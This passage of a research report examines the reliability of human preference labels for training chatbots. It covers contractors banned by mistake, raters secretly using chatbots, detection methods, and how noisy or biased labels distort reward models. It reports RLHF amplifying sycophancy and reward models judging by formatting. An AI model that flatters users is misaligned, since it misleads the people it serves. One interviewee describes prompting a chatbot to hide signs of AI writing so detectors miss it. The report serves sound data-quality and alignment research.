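An error rate can't be calculated from that number, because the total number of bans is unknown. A thousand mistakes would be half of 2,000 bans but only 2% of 50,000. The list also leaves out any mistaken bans that Scale never recognised as mistakes. The leak itself harmed the people labelled as cheats, since anyone with the link could see the accusation next to their email address.

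A disputed rejection can affect someone's income. Bulba Ice, a related Scale project, paid small businesses for data about their work rather than for ratings. Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, earned $2,100 for three datasets and then submitted 37 more. Months later, Scale's subsidiary Remotasks rejected all 37 because they repeated certain questions, which she says a manager had told her was allowed. She believes the company owes her $25,000, according to Inc.'s *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024).

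Contractors who complained about late payments lost access to the project's Slack channel, and one participant said Remotasks deactivated at least 50 accounts. Scale said it had told every participant what had happened to their submissions and had paid for all eligible submissions, but several participants disputed this. A former manager told Inc. that they had been the only manager on a project with more than 1,000 contractors and had been ordered not to answer questions.

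Accused raters need a way to respond, because they may have evidence the vendor lacks. In the image study, the organisers refused to pay people who had worked much faster than others, and some of them wrote in to argue their case. Ye's finding that speed was a poor sign of carelessness suggests some of them may have been right. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reports that contractors still complain of opaque dismissals.

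The vendor also loses when gold items mark honest workers as spammers. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) warns that these workers may not come back, and cites research suggesting that it is better to treat everyone as honest than to risk this. That seems too lenient for a project like Bulba, where supervisors could see gibberish in the submissions. Anthropic took a middle course in 2022, banning only "a small number" of raters who gave very poor data, according to Coyne.

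Removing raters can also change the final labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so a vendor that removed them as careless would also raise the average harm score in its data. The researchers don't know whether this would produce a better reward model.

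In the example with 2% cheats, banning everyone the detector flags would remove 49 honest raters along with 18 cheats. That is worthwhile only if keeping one cheat does at least 2.7 times as much damage as losing one honest rater. The vendor could instead hold back a flagged person's labels for a few days, give them more gold items and ask them to explain some of their choices. If they turn out to be honest, the vendor can release the labels and pay them for the extra time.

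## Raters who use language models to do the rating

In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said this happened all the time and that nothing got people removed faster. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor. The company said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

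OpenAI can pay a cent or two to have a model judge which of two answers is better. If a contractor secretly uses a model to choose, OpenAI pays the human rate for a model's judgement.

In LLM-assisted rating, the rater takes the choice, the written reason or part of either from a language model. A reviewer who looks for machine-written text will catch raters who read both answers and pick one themselves but have a chatbot write up the reason, even though their labels are genuine. The same reviewer will miss raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better and then explain its choice in their own words.

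### Catching people without a detector

The OpenAI project documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because they "are not reliable." *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier research. Detectors do much worse on paraphrased text and on text that differs from what they were developed on. Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder still to identify.

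Reviewers therefore look for repeated words, too many em dashes and very fast work. Contractors also post examples in Slack and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes. The contractors may be good at spotting AI or may just be suspicious, since nobody finds out whether they are right unless the writer admits to using it.

The documents also forbid reviewers to tell anyone why they suspect a rater used AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This leaves an honest rater with no way to answer the accusation. Scale AI's list of wrongly banned contractors showed that vendors make mistakes.

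New Scientist interviewed data workers in 2026 who admitted using chatbots against the rules, and HuffPost Greece summarised their accounts. "Alice" said the practice was widespread and that every company she had worked for tried to stop it. She avoided detection by telling the chatbot to leave out the usual signs of AI writing. She thought companies that wanted good data should offer good contracts instead of low pay and projects that end without warning.

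"Bob" used AI in his own work and was then promoted to a job that included catching other workers who used it. A monitoring tool took screenshots of workers' computers at random times, and he checked them for ChatGPT in a browser tab or minimised window. Some workers had desktop folders whose names revealed that they were using AI. The platform is Outlier and the tool is Hubstaff, according to extracts from the article in a forum thread that Infrapink started.

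Screenshots can work well for catching a rater who uses a chatbot on the same computer. Suppose the tool takes a screenshot every ten minutes, and the chatbot is visible for 20 seconds of each ten-minute interval. Each screenshot has a 1 in 30 chance of showing the chatbot, so the chance that at least one does over a five-hour day is about 64%. Screenshots can't catch a rater who uses a chatbot on a phone.

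"Carol" first asked a model to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through a model. She now uses one model to write scenarios and another to create the files that go with them. These are only a few people, and some of what they describe is writing rather than rating, so we can't tell from their accounts how many preference labels come from chatbots.

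### How common it is

Researchers have measured AI use mainly in surveys and writing tasks. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* distinguishes people who use a language model as an assistant from AI agents that pose as participants and complete the whole survey. Mechanical Turk and Prolific prohibit both.

Three studies examined people's use of AI assistants. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then looked for AI use with keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and checked by hand whether each participant suspected of using AI could have typed the answer. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative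 AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people whether they used AI.

Two other studies looked for automated agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific paid for, covered 5,200 respondents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) used a different set of tests on seven platforms.

| Where | What the researchers counted | Share |
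|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Workers who probably used a language model to write a summary | 33% to 46% |
| Prolific, May to July 2025 | Participants who pasted text or typed too little to have written their answers | About 9% |
| An online research platform | Participants who said they used a language model for open-ended questions | 34% |
| Twelve survey panels | Responses that probably came from automated agents | Under 1% |
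| Mechanical Turk, in the same study | Responses that probably came from automated agents | About 16% |
| Seven platforms, 2026 | Participants who failed tests for AI agents | 6% to 41% |

The figures of 9% and 34% could both be right. The keystroke study counted only people who were detected in three studies where researchers had tried to discourage cheating. Its method would miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it out, though it may have counted people who got help from another person. The 34% depends on people admitting to AI use, and may include some who use it only occasionally.

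Researchers often first notice the problem in the writing. Janet Xu, who worked on the self-report study, heard about it from a colleague who was getting longer survey answers with fewer typos. Xu told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the answers were also suspiciously nice, whereas survey respondents are usually a bit snarky.

Ordinary quality checks may favour people who cheat by using language models. In the keystroke study, these people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations but answered related questionnaire items less consistently. A preference rater with the same habits might give excellent written reasons for careless choices.

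The low figure for automated agents is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a trial, Prolific's detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had declined to collaborate on the study, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that nobody could verify it because outside researchers had no access to the detector.

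Westwood had already built an agent that imitates human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. Prolific's trial included 25 AI-completed surveys from each of five systems, so a perfect score doesn't show that the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

The higher figures have problems too. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports failure rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk, but 2.4% of people the researchers had verified in person also failed. If genuine Prolific participants failed at that rate and every agent failed, about 3.7% of the sample would be agents. Careless people may fail more often than the verified group did, which would make the true share lower.

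Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, has shown how easily researchers can mistake people for bots. His team investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data, which others had blamed on bots. When the team showed these respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that people were behind suspicious accounts. Litman says CloudResearch can identify AI agents almost perfectly, but the company, like Prolific, has a commercial interest in that claim.

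For a developer buying preference labels, the main worry is that real people will use chatbots to do the rating, so a low number of automated agents is only slightly reassuring. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* also found signs of people using language models, particularly on difficult or open-ended questions, and treated this separately from automated agents.

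Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. This is the share of researchers who noticed AI use, not the share of answers that came from AI. Most of the 44 inferred it from writing style and suspiciously fast work, but workers had volunteered the information to nine of them. Nine of the 155 researchers also said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

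All these figures come from surveys and written answers. A preference rater who only clicks on the better answer leaves no text for a reviewer to inspect. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about multiple-choice labels in general. Veselovsky's team doubted that its estimate would apply to tasks less suited to language models, but comparing two answers suits them well. Pasting both into a chatbot takes seconds and could save a rater ten minutes of reading. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many preference raters do this.

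### How a suggestion changes the answer

A rater who consults a model may still feel that the final choice is their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much a model's suggestions influenced 410 participants recruited through Prolific. Most of the work involved marking themes, such as family and friends or mistrust of vaccines, in 200 quotations from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination.

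Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked without help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, an open model from Meta. The suggestions appeared as a list or as highlighted choices on the form, and participants could ignore them.

The suggestions did not save time. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may be due to an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

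The majority of participants applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, even in the group that knew the suggestions came from AI. Highlighting the suggestions on the form raised the share of suggested labels that all five participants applied from 8% to 38%.

These changes could alter a study's conclusions about how common a motive is. Most raters working unaided agreed that people talked about basing their vaccine decisions on data in four of the 200 quotations, but when raters saw GPT-4's list, most agreed on 19, nearly five times as many.

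Overall, 11.6% of participants failed simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, and the suggestions made no significant difference to this rate. This suggests that participants had not simply stopped paying attention, and that a vendor relying on similar checks would not notice a problem.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when labels are missing or wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the unaided majority's labels were used as the correct answers and 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own answers were the same. A developer would similarly overestimate an AI judge's accuracy if it tested the judge on labels that raters had copied from a similar model.

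The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. The themes were subjective and unaided participants often disagreed, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. The task also differed from comparing chatbot answers, and the models are now old. But these participants had no particular reason to follow the model, and a rater who opens a chatbot to save time would probably rely on it more.

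### When the model does better than the crowd

Gold items would expose raters who copied a model's answers if the model often got those items wrong, but recent models match trained people on some labelling tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it contained negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, answered independently, as did 13 language models. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers and gave each 20 texts from one study.

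The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

| | Students with one another | Models with students, except the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies on which students agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies on which students agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The crowd workers consistently agreed with the students less than the models did, so a worker who secretly copied a recent model's answers would probably have looked more accurate than one who read the texts. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to discourage this.

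The comparison may slightly overstate how well the models perform. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to write the instructions that everyone followed. The students had no training sessions and did not discuss difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more. A model that can recognise negative campaigning also may not be able to predict which of two answers a person would prefer to receive.

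The harm from a label copied from a model depends on what the developer wanted. If raters were supposed to apply a written policy, an accurate model may give the intended judgement, in which case the developer has mainly wasted money. If they were supposed to say which joke they found funnier, the label is false evidence about human taste, even when most people would have made the same choice.

### Why agreement hides copying

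Copying can also make a vendor's agreement figures look better. Suppose two honest raters choose the same answer on 75% of pairs, and then half the workforce starts copying one model. The copiers occasionally overrule the model, so they agree with one another on 95% of pairs rather than all of them. They agree with honest raters on 75%, so overall agreement rises.

If the vendor gives each pair to two raters chosen at random from a large workforce, a quarter of pairs go to two honest raters, half go to one honest rater and one copier, and a quarter go to two copiers:

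measured agreement = (0.25 × 75%) + (0.50 × 75%) + (0.25 × 95%) = 80%

The vendor could report an improvement of five percentage points even though half its raters had stopped doing the work themselves. If fewer raters copied, the change would be harder to notice.

| Share of raters who copy the model | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 75.2% |
| 25% | 76.3% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 86.3% |
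| 100% | 95% |

Only pairs that go to two raters who copy raise the rate. When a tenth of the raters copy, that is one pair in a hundred.

Agreement scores for individual raters are misleading too. When half the workforce copies, a copier agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 85% of the time and an honest rater only 75%. A vendor that dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would mostly dismiss honest ones. Dawid and Skene's weighted method could give the copiers' labels more weight for the same reason.

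Each copied label in this example is as accurate as an honest one. If every pair has one intended answer and honest raters make independent mistakes, 75% agreement means that each is right about 85% of the time. The copiers are also right about 85% of the time, because they match honest raters as often as honest raters match each other. Buying two more labels per pair and taking the majority vote would raise accuracy to 94% with honest raters but only to 87% with copiers, because copiers mostly make the same mistakes.

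*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model could join a group of human annotators without standing out. The test combines Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score, with repeated resampling of the data and a check that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers could use it to decide whether a model can replace a person. But if a rater secretly used a model that passes, a vendor wouldn't be able to detect it from agreement scores.

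### Looking for what the model missed

Agreement between raters is more informative when the vendor can compare their answers with a language model's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose collecting a model's labels for some of the tasks, then measuring whether raters' answers are still related after accounting for those labels. Two honest raters should sometimes notice the same thing that the model's labels don't reflect, which should not happen if both copied the model.

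Suppose, as a simplified example, that the model chose answer A on 100 pairs and that B is actually better on 20 of them. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time will choose B on about 26 pairs, 18 correctly and 8 by mistake. Two such raters will both choose B on about 17 pairs. If their disagreements with the model were unrelated, they would both choose B on only about 7.

Suppose two copiers each change the model's answer on five randomly chosen pairs to look less suspicious. They will both choose B on the same pair only about once in every 400 pairs, as expected by chance. They agree very often, but almost all of that agreement comes from copying the model.

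This method needs no gold items or written reasons, but the vendor must have at least two labels each for many pairs. It also needs labels from the model that raters are using, or one that makes similar mistakes. In Schroeder's experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's better than either matched the majority labels from unaided raters (an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.44 and 0.47), so labels from a different model might still help. But if many raters used a model with unfamiliar mistakes, their shared errors could look like human insight.

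An honest rater can also get a low score if the pairs are so easy that everyone agrees with the model, or if the rater notices nothing that the model misses. The score is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone. It is more useful for deciding which tasks still need people, because a low score across a whole project suggests that the developer could get much the same labels from a model.

### Allowing help and recording it

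A complete ban also rules out help that could improve a label. A rater comparing two long programs might miss a bug that a model would find. Carol first used AI to check that she had followed the guidelines. If raters have to hide such help, the developer can't tell which labels a model influenced or teach raters to use models well.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes its labels as human annotation but lets annotators use search engines, general chatbots and models that specialise in subjects such as mathematics or programming. Annotators must use a search engine when a task involves checking facts. For programming tasks, they tell a model to run the code and check whether it works. They may not leave the labelling entirely to a model, and they remain responsible for the final choice.

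The project keeps these labels separate from those that models produce. People label the "gold" set, and language models label a larger "silver" set, using similar gold pairs as examples. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones. They then retrieve more pairs like those that were difficult for the reward model, and the language models label them. The researchers retrieve up to eight similar pairs for a gold pair that the reward model got wrong, and two for one that it got right with 82% confidence.

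After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They automatically filtered the rest of the 40 million they had collected and trained their final reward models on 26 million of the total. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven public tests. The best earlier open reward model they compared it with was nearly nine times as large and averaged 73.8.

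Testing on the gold set alone could have exaggerated this success. Its labellers could consult language models, so a reward model trained on other language models' choices might match the gold labels partly because language models influenced both. The public tests are better evidence because the project's annotators did not label them. The researchers also report that human annotation and the strict protocol both contributed to the result, which is an argument against letting models do all the labelling.

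A developer that lets raters consult a language model can reduce the model's influence by asking them to choose before they see its comments, then recording the first choice and any change. Suppose a rater changes 10 of 100 choices after seeing the comments. An expert can check just those ten. If eight changes corrected mistakes, such as missing a date, the assistance is worth keeping. If the rater gave up eight good choices because the comments sounded confident, the developer should change what it shows raters.

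Showing raters evidence may be safer than showing them a model's verdict. A model could point to the sentence that contains a doubtful dose and let a pharmacist decide whether it is dangerous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing a model's confidence or several alternatives might also make people's answers less uniform, though they did not test this.

The developer should also have raters label a random sample of pairs without a language model's help, under closer supervision. If these labels start to differ from the assisted ones, an expert can find out whether the assistance is correcting errors or replacing people's preferences with the model's.

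Models can also help before anyone starts rating. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another much more on texts the students had disagreed about. They recommend having several models label the material and sending people the cases where the models disagree. In one of their studies, clearer instructions raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed more with the students. A developer could use the same approach to find gaps in its guidelines, as long as people also check some cases where the models agree, since models can make the same mistake.

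Letting raters use language models openly won't remove the temptation to have a model do all the rating, and it may not make raters any faster. It makes most sense for claims that someone can check. A ban on using them is worth keeping when a developer wants to know which of two poems people enjoy more, because there is no fact for a model to look up.

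## What faulty labels do to the trained model

Some faulty labels will reach the developer however carefully a vendor checks its raters. Random mistakes mostly weaken what the reward model learns, but a habit that many raters share can lead it to learn the wrong preference, even if the number of careless raters is the same.

### Random mistakes

Take a pair of answers, and let p be the share of careful raters who would choose answer A. Let e be the flip rate, which is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the intended judgement. A label for A can come from an intended A recorded correctly, with probability (1 − e)p, or from an intended B recorded wrongly, with probability e(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

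observed share choosing A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Suppose 20% of raters answer at random. Half of their choices will be right by luck, so e is 0.10 and the observed share is 0.8p + 0.10. If 70% of careful raters prefer A, 66% of the labels will be for A. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, which is 0.8 of its original size.

A developer needs more labels to measure a smaller lead equally well. The random variation in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so when the lead in a near-even choice shrinks to 80% of its original size, the developer needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many labels.

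| Flip rate | Share of the signal left | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.23 times |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.56 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |

As long as the flip rate is below 50%, the answer that careful raters prefer still wins on average. A developer can therefore offset modest random error by buying more labels, though this would be very expensive at a flip rate of 40%.

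Random errors also limit how confident the reward model can become. If every careful rater prefers answer A but 20% of the labels are flipped at random, only 80% of the labels will favor A. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a single pair of answers. An ordinary reward model's confidence settled near 80% with 20% of the labels flipped, and near 60% with 40% flipped.

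### A habit that raters share

Suppose 80% of raters are careful and prefer the shorter answer 55% of the time, while the other 20% always pick the longer one, the shortcut that Scale AI caught in 2019. Raters then choose the shorter answer in 0.80 × 55%, or 44%, of comparisons, so the reward model will learn to prefer the longer answer.

Buying more labels won't help. With 100 labels, the shorter answer would still win a majority by chance about one time in ten. With 10,000 it almost never would, so the developer would only become more certain of the wrong preference.

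Close preferences are the easiest to reverse. If careful raters favour the shorter answer 55% of the time, its lead disappears when 9% of all raters always pick the longer one. If careful raters favour the shorter answer 70% of the time, it takes 29%.

Training the chatbot can then magnify the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of reinforcement learning:

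new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), not the flip rate, r is the reward model's score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the chatbot initially gives the shorter and longer answers equally often, and β is 5. The score gap in the table is the shorter answer's score minus the longer one's, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

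| Raters | Shorter answer's share of labels | Score gap | Shorter answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 20% choose at random | 54% | 0.16 | 69% |
| 20% always pick the longer answer | 44% | −0.24 | 23% |

The raters who choose at random make the chatbot slightly less likely to give the answer careful raters prefer. If the same number of raters instead share a shortcut, the chatbot gives the other answer more than three quarters of the time.

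Working conditions might also push many raters towards the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to reward different answers. If so, people on the same project could shift together, and their agreement rate would still look good. No measurements support this hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from moderating harmful content rather than comparing answers. But a time limit that is too short for everyone could have a similar effect, because raters would more often choose whichever answer looks more thorough at a glance.

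### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers usually study faulty labels by corrupting some on purpose. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early test with summaries and chatbot conversations. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and trained a smaller language model on the resulting labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They then measured how often the smaller model's answers after DPO beat its answers from before.

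When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The derivation above predicts this kind of acceleration, because raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half. Training still improved the model overall with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse with 50% wrong.

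Gao's team also compared purely random labelling errors with two kinds that were more likely when the answers were close in quality. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. But none consistently favoured a feature such as length, so this result doesn't show that habits shared by raters are harmless.

Faulty labels can damage a reward model without much reducing its accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed, although their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and random errors mostly shrink the gap between the scores.

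*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same problem with the preference data Anthropic published in 2022. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models by only 0.9 percentage points, but changed which answer it preferred in 11% of the test pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between this model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The larger model's gap halved when about 33% were reversed.

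Wu then used reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than choosing at random. The scores it gave its own choices still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

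Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, but they would still label many of them correctly. Wu reversed all the labels in that close group, so the experiment resembles a shared bias more than ordinary carelessness.

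Wang and colleagues measured the effect on chatbots' answers, again using Anthropic's data. They either trained a reward model and used it to choose the best of 20 answers, or trained the chatbot directly with DPO. They then used GPT-5 to compare the new answers with the chatbot's answers before preference training. The table shows how often the new answers won.

| Model and method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
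|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

With 40% of labels reversed, the Qwen reward model's choices lost to the chatbot's ordinary answers more often than they won. The true share of wrong labels was higher than the percentage in each column heading, because the original data already contained mistakes. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, for example, reversing another 20% at random would make 32% of the labels wrong.

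*TLRS-DPO* (2026) similarly found that reversing 20% of labels at random reduced ordinary DPO's win rate by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions.

Most of these experiments are a good guide to what happens when raters click without reading. They are less informative about raters who misread an instruction or use a shortcut, because random reversals are as likely on obvious pairs as on difficult ones and don't favour any particular kind of answer. They also count the original label as correct, even on pairs where careful people would disagree.

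### Length, tone and flattery

The copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summarising project are the clearest case of a rater's habit turning up in the trained model.

Length bias is common in reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists it among their known biases, along with flattery and a preference for familiar knowledge. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random reversals don't favour long answers, so the reward model may have learned less about content and relied more on length. However, some long answers deserve their higher scores, and the correlation doesn't distinguish them from padded ones.

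A model can also choose the right answer for superficial reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert rejected one answer because it exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected the same answer, but its explanation cited the other answer's emojis and headings and mentioned neither fault. Raters' labels may not have caused this, since o3-mini is a general language model that was being used as a judge. But a reward model that learned to judge by formatting would look accurate until it compared a good answer with a worse one that was better formatted.

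The evidence on confident tone is weaker. The study of legal advice and the experiment by Wen's team both hint that people reward answers that sound convincing, but neither isolates confident tone and measures how it affects raters' choices and, through them, a trained chatbot.

The evidence on flattery covers more of the steps from raters' labels to the trained model. A 2024 analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Raters might find agreement kinder, or they might share the user's mistake.

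Shapira's team then gave public reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed got the higher average score. When the reward model selected from a larger set of candidate replies to these questions, it more often picked one that agreed with the user. On the other questions, a larger set made it pick such replies less often.

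The experiment shows that a biased reward model can increase flattery, but the researchers did not trace the bias to particular raters. They suspect flattery will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but a developer that collects labels from its users should test it.

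### Relabelling a sample

A developer can check labels it has already received by asking its own staff to relabel a random sample. This assumes that the staff understand the instructions and know enough to judge the answers. They will probably make some mistakes too, which the developer needs to allow for.

Suppose the staff disagree with 26% of the delivered labels but make mistakes on 10% of pairs themselves. If the two groups make mistakes independently, the vendor's flip rate is:

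e = (0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 20%

The developer can estimate the staff's own error rate by having two of them label the same pairs separately. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of the pairs.

Published error rates are a poor substitute for this check. Gao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in preference data at 20% to 40%, but their only figure for human raters comes from one set of test questions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to look for suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one and 47.8% in another. A true flip rate of 47.8% would leave less than 5% of the signal, so the software probably also flagged many close calls and honest disagreements.

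The relabelled sample can also reveal a shared bias. If staff choose the shorter answer 55% of the time and it wins in only 44% of the delivered labels, a sample of 400 pairs should be enough to show that the difference isn't due to chance. The developer can make the same comparison for flattery, confidence or any other feature it is worried about. It should keep these pairs out of the training data so that it can test the reward model on them later.

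Staff who recheck a label should judge the answers before seeing it. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between answers and then justify some of their choices. Four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. One person, asked to choose between explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, defended the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate". Staff who see a faulty label could similarly find reasons to support it.

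Staff who relabel pairs can erase a legitimate minority judgement if they treat their own taste as the correct answer. They need a way to mark pairs on which careful people could reasonably disagree, and the developer should leave those pairs out of its estimate of the flip rate.

### Weighting raters

A developer that knows which rater gave each label can give more weight to raters who seem reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability together, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, and uses the estimates in training. Its data came from MultiPref, which identifies its raters, and HelpSteer2, which doesn't. For HelpSteer2, the researchers had to use each label's position in the data as a stand-in for the rater, which they acknowledge could make the reliability estimates less accurate. A buyer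 can avoid this problem by asking the vendor for an anonymous code for each rater.

Weighting assumes that the more reliable raters are right when raters disagree. A rater might match the consensus on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 20% of pairs about her own community, where she notices things that the others miss. If those pairs make up 30% of her work, her overall agreement is 69%. Dawid and Skene's method would give her a weight of 0.8 (ln(0.69/0.31)), compared with 2.2 (ln(0.90/0.10)) for a rater with 90% accuracy. Her vote would count for about a third as much as that rater's, even on ordinary pairs, which she judges equally well.

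The developer could estimate a rater's reliability separately for each kind of task, but she would still look unreliable on tasks where she had good reason to disagree with the majority. It is safer to base the weight given to each rater's labels on factual questions whose answers an expert has checked.

Weighting can also go wrong if the standard that raters are compared against is uncertain. For their method of judging ChatGPT users, Cai and Li suggest using a few dozen expert labels to estimate how often the stronger of two models should win. With 50 labels, that estimate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. When the two models are close, the estimate is too imprecise to tell an attentive user from one who often guesses.

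### Filtering and reversing labels

Filtering removes suspicious labels before or during training. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a reward model clearly preferred one answer. This improved the trained model when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though a good setting of the filter removed more than half the data. It didn't help with purely random errors, because these were just as common among the pairs that remained. Gao's team filtered with the same reward model they had used to define the correct labels, whereas a real developer has no model that is always right.

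Pan and colleagues developed a method for leaving out labels that don't fit those of similar prompts and answers. They tested it by flipping labels in three datasets and training reward models on the resulting data. They then used the reward models to train chatbots. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.745 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.727 after ordinary training. The gain on another safety test was larger, from 0.217 to 0.268.

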